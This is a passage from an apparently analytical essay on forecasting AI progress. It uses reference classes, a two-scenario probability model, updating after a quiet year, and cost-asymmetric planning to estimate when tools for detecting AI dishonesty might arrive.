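Here r measures how well forecasters can predict cases of this kind, from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfectly). A rough estimate of r is twice the share of pairs that a forecaster could put in the right order, minus 1. In their example, an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, the average for such books is 4,000, and the editor can pick the better seller of two books 80 percent of the time. Then r is 0.6 and the corrected estimate is 8,800 copies.

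Suppose forecasters of AI can order 65 percent of pairs correctly, so that r is 0.3. The table applies the formula to the three-year claim, using invented but plausible averages:

| Reference class | What a three-year claim usually took | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Faculties that people tried to build by hand before 2012 | 12 years (ratio 4) | 9.3 years |
| Benchmark scores forecast since 2021 | 2 years (ratio 0.67) | 2.3 years |

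One class adds more than six years to the estimate and the other subtracts about eight months, so the choice of class matters more than the formula applied afterwards.

A claim about detecting dishonesty can reasonably be compared with claims about older faculties or with claims about recent benchmarks. Like the older faculties, detecting dishonesty is broad, lacks an agreed test and may need a new idea. As with recent benchmarks, researchers can use learned systems and fast computers, and AI now does some of the research. But the older claims are largely famous failures, and the benchmark claims are mostly short-term forecasts about problems that a program can grade.

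Recent forecasts also do not all err in the same direction, so a correction has to suit the forecaster as well as the subject. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared events with AI 2027, a detailed scenario of very fast progress, and found that quantitative measures had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised that figure to about 75 percent. The two figures correspond to an overrun ratio of roughly 1.3 to 1.5. Shortening that scenario's timeline because benchmark forecasts had been too slow would have made it less accurate.

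It also cannot be a general rule about new technology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants in a 2022 tournament expected too little of AI and too much of green technology. The median expert predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

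Armstrong and colleagues observe that people rarely justify grouping past cases together. They suggest testing a grouping by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the pattern would survive. If video games had never created a mass market for graphics processors, learned vision would probably have arrived later, and the average ratio for the older class would be higher. The exact ratio of 4 is therefore partly an accident, but the conclusion that hand-built faculties took much longer than planned would still hold.

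### How much reference classes help

Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged that nobody had systematically tested their procedure. The best evidence since then comes from roads and railways. Britain made reference-class forecasting compulsory for major public projects in 2003. Park (2021) found in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* that the average cost overrun then fell from 38 to 5 percent. British projects beat their target for finishing within budget by 12 percent, while American projects, which did not use the method, fell 17 percent short.

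This is encouraging, but the comparison over time is imperfect. Britain no longer held the records of the earlier projects, so Park took the 38 percent from an older Treasury study. Lower overruns also don't necessarily mean cheaper projects. A railway that costs £138 million exceeds a £100 million budget by 38 percent, but a £131 million budget by only 5 percent. The larger budget is a better forecast, which is the purpose of the method, but managers may spend spare money because they have it.

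Reference-class forecasting can also fail. *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation* follows a 23.6-billion-kroner Danish project to replace railway signals. The project missed its objectives even though planners had used the method. One failure does not show that the method is useless on average, but the study argues that estimates always depend on the efforts of the people who make them. This is a serious problem for AI, where a company could choose whichever reference class suits its announcement. Planners also have many finished roads to compare, but only a handful of mental faculties have a long record of claims.

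### Combining the possibilities

Nobody can know in advance which class the new claim belongs to, so it makes sense to use both. Let p be the chance that existing methods will be enough once people have improved and extended them. Suppose the median wait is 2 years if they are enough and 12 years if they are not, as in the table. The chance of success within three years is

P = p(1 − 2^(−3/2)) + (1 − p)(1 − 2^(−3/12))

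where ^ means "to the power of".

The formula assumes exponential waiting times, so the chance of success in the coming month stays the same however long people have already tried. If the median is 2 years, half of such efforts are still unsuccessful after 2 years and a quarter after 4. After 3 years the share is 2^(−3/2), or 35 percent, so the chance of success by then is about 65 percent. With a median of 12 years, 84 percent are still unsuccessful after 3 years, so the chance is about 16 percent. The formula weights these two chances by p and 1 − p.

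If p is 0.4, the result is 0.4 × 0.646 + 0.6 × 0.159, or about 35 percent. If p is 0.8, it is about 55 percent. People who disagree about the claim may therefore be disagreeing about whether existing methods are enough, and they can look for evidence on that question. With these medians, P cannot exceed 65 percent, even for someone certain that existing methods are enough. To reach 90 percent, that person would have to expect a median wait of about 11 months.

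Averaging the dates instead of the chances gives a worse answer. With p at 0.4, the weighted average of the two medians is 8 years, and a single exponential wait with that median gives only a 23 percent chance within three years. Todd made a similar mistake in early 2025. His forecasts often fell halfway between AI's older, slower trend and its recent, faster one, and progress then followed the faster one.

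The model uses the same chance of success for every month, which is unrealistic. It gives a 15 percent chance of success in the first year, when running the tests alone might take most of that year. The inputs are also judgements, so a result of 35.4 percent is no more informative than "about a third".

Both possibilities may also be wrong. Sempere warns that in forecasting AI the true explanation may be one that nobody has considered, as when most observers failed to foresee language models. A forecaster can partly allow for this by adding a 10 percent chance that no method will ever work and reducing the weight on the 12-year wait from 60 to 50 percent. This change matters more in long forecasts, lowering the three-year chance only from 35 to 34 percent but the thirty-year chance from 89 to 81 percent.

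Asking several people for p helps. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was substantially more accurate than a typical individual's, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. But individual forecasters did no better than a program that extended existing trends, and even the medians did not clearly beat it. A larger group is also not always better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs roughly tied with professional forecasters, while a team of all 274 programs did much worse.

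Such programs make a second opinion easy to get, but they may be weaker on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else is true. Both medians in the model are conditional forecasts. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that the programs now match the best people on ordinary questions, but that they did significantly worse on conditional ones in a test about a year earlier. Alexander also calls AI progress an anomaly, because forecasting techniques that work well elsewhere seem to fail there.

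### Setting the next check

Waiting until the end of 2029 to look at the claim again would waste evidence. If a year passes without success, this counts against the existing methods, because they would have had a 29 percent chance of succeeding by then, compared with 6 percent for the slower route. Starting from a p of 0.4, the new value is

0.4 × 0.707 ÷ (0.4 × 0.707 + 0.6 × 0.944) = 0.33

The chance of success in the remaining two years is then 24 percent. One quiet year should therefore lower confidence in the claim but is far from refuting it.

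Progress can come well before a forecast's end date. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel to predict the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would be able to complete 80 percent of the time by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the evaluation group METR reported a model that managed 3 hours and 6 minutes. Anyone who waited until December to check the forecast would have learned of this result seven months late.

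For the detection claim, it seems sensible to check first after six months, and again whenever someone publishes a test on lies that researchers didn't plant. The forecaster should write down beforehand which results would raise or lower p, and by roughly how much, because it is easy to treat any result as support afterwards. Regular deadlines also build a record. The State of AI Report, an annual review, makes predictions for the following year and then grades them. By its own grading, 33 of 69 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses.

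However, frequent checks can wrongly favor people who always predict no change. Sempere gives the example of a disaster with a 2 percent chance of happening each year. Until the disaster happens, someone who correctly says 2 percent will have a slightly worse record than someone who says zero, and there is an 82 percent chance that ten years will pass without one (0.98¹⁰). A few checks that find no change are therefore little reason to trust someone who always predicts that result.

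### When errors have unequal costs

Whether to act on a claim depends on the stakes as well as the probability. Suppose the loss from being caught unprepared for a dangerous AI ability is 20 times the expense of preparing, and that preparing prevents the whole loss. Preparing is then worthwhile whenever the chance of the ability arriving is above 1 in 20. Kahneman and Tversky noted that choices often depend on extreme outcomes, so a forecaster's best guess may matter less than the range around it.

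Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecaster gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high in 2025. OpenAI did raise it. That forecast was not necessarily a bad one, but anyone who read it as "probably not" and made no preparations would have been caught off guard.

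The same reasoning applies in reverse to safeguards. If a company plans to depend on a lie detector that has a 35 percent chance of existing in three years, it will probably have to manage without one. Some people therefore argue for planning as if dangerous abilities will come early and safeguards late.

With p at 0.4, the model gives a median wait of about 5.4 years for the detector, but anyone who wants to be 80 percent sure of having it must allow 19 years. Both figures come from the same beliefs, and the 19 years is a planning assumption rather than a forecast. British planners make a similar distinction between a budget that has a chosen chance of being enough and the most likely cost. If a planner published the 19 years as a forecast, it would look extremely pessimistic, and a scorer would be right to mark it that way.

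One objection is that this policy can count pessimism twice. Suppose a researcher who believes that p is 0.4 reports 0.2 to be safe. The three-year chance drops from 35 to 26 percent, and a planner who takes this as the researcher's honest view will add a second margin. Combining two bad cases has a similar effect. If the dangerous ability has a 10 percent chance of coming very early, the safeguard has a 10 percent chance of coming very late, and the two are independent, the chance of both is 1 percent. The planner may think they are preparing for a one-in-ten case when it is one in a hundred. The remedy is for forecasters to report what they believe and for planners to add the margin once, where others can see it.

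The two dates are probably not independent, either. AI that speeds up research could make both the dangerous ability and the safeguard arrive sooner, which would make an early danger with a late safeguard even less likely than 1 percent. But research on safeguards may speed up less, because no program can score trustworthiness. Estimating the gap between the two dates directly is therefore better than taking the worst date for each. Planners should also count the downside of preparing too early, including lost trust if they repeatedly prepare for dangers that do not arrive. If the downside of preparation were 10 units instead of 1, preparing would be worthwhile only if the danger was more than 50 percent likely.
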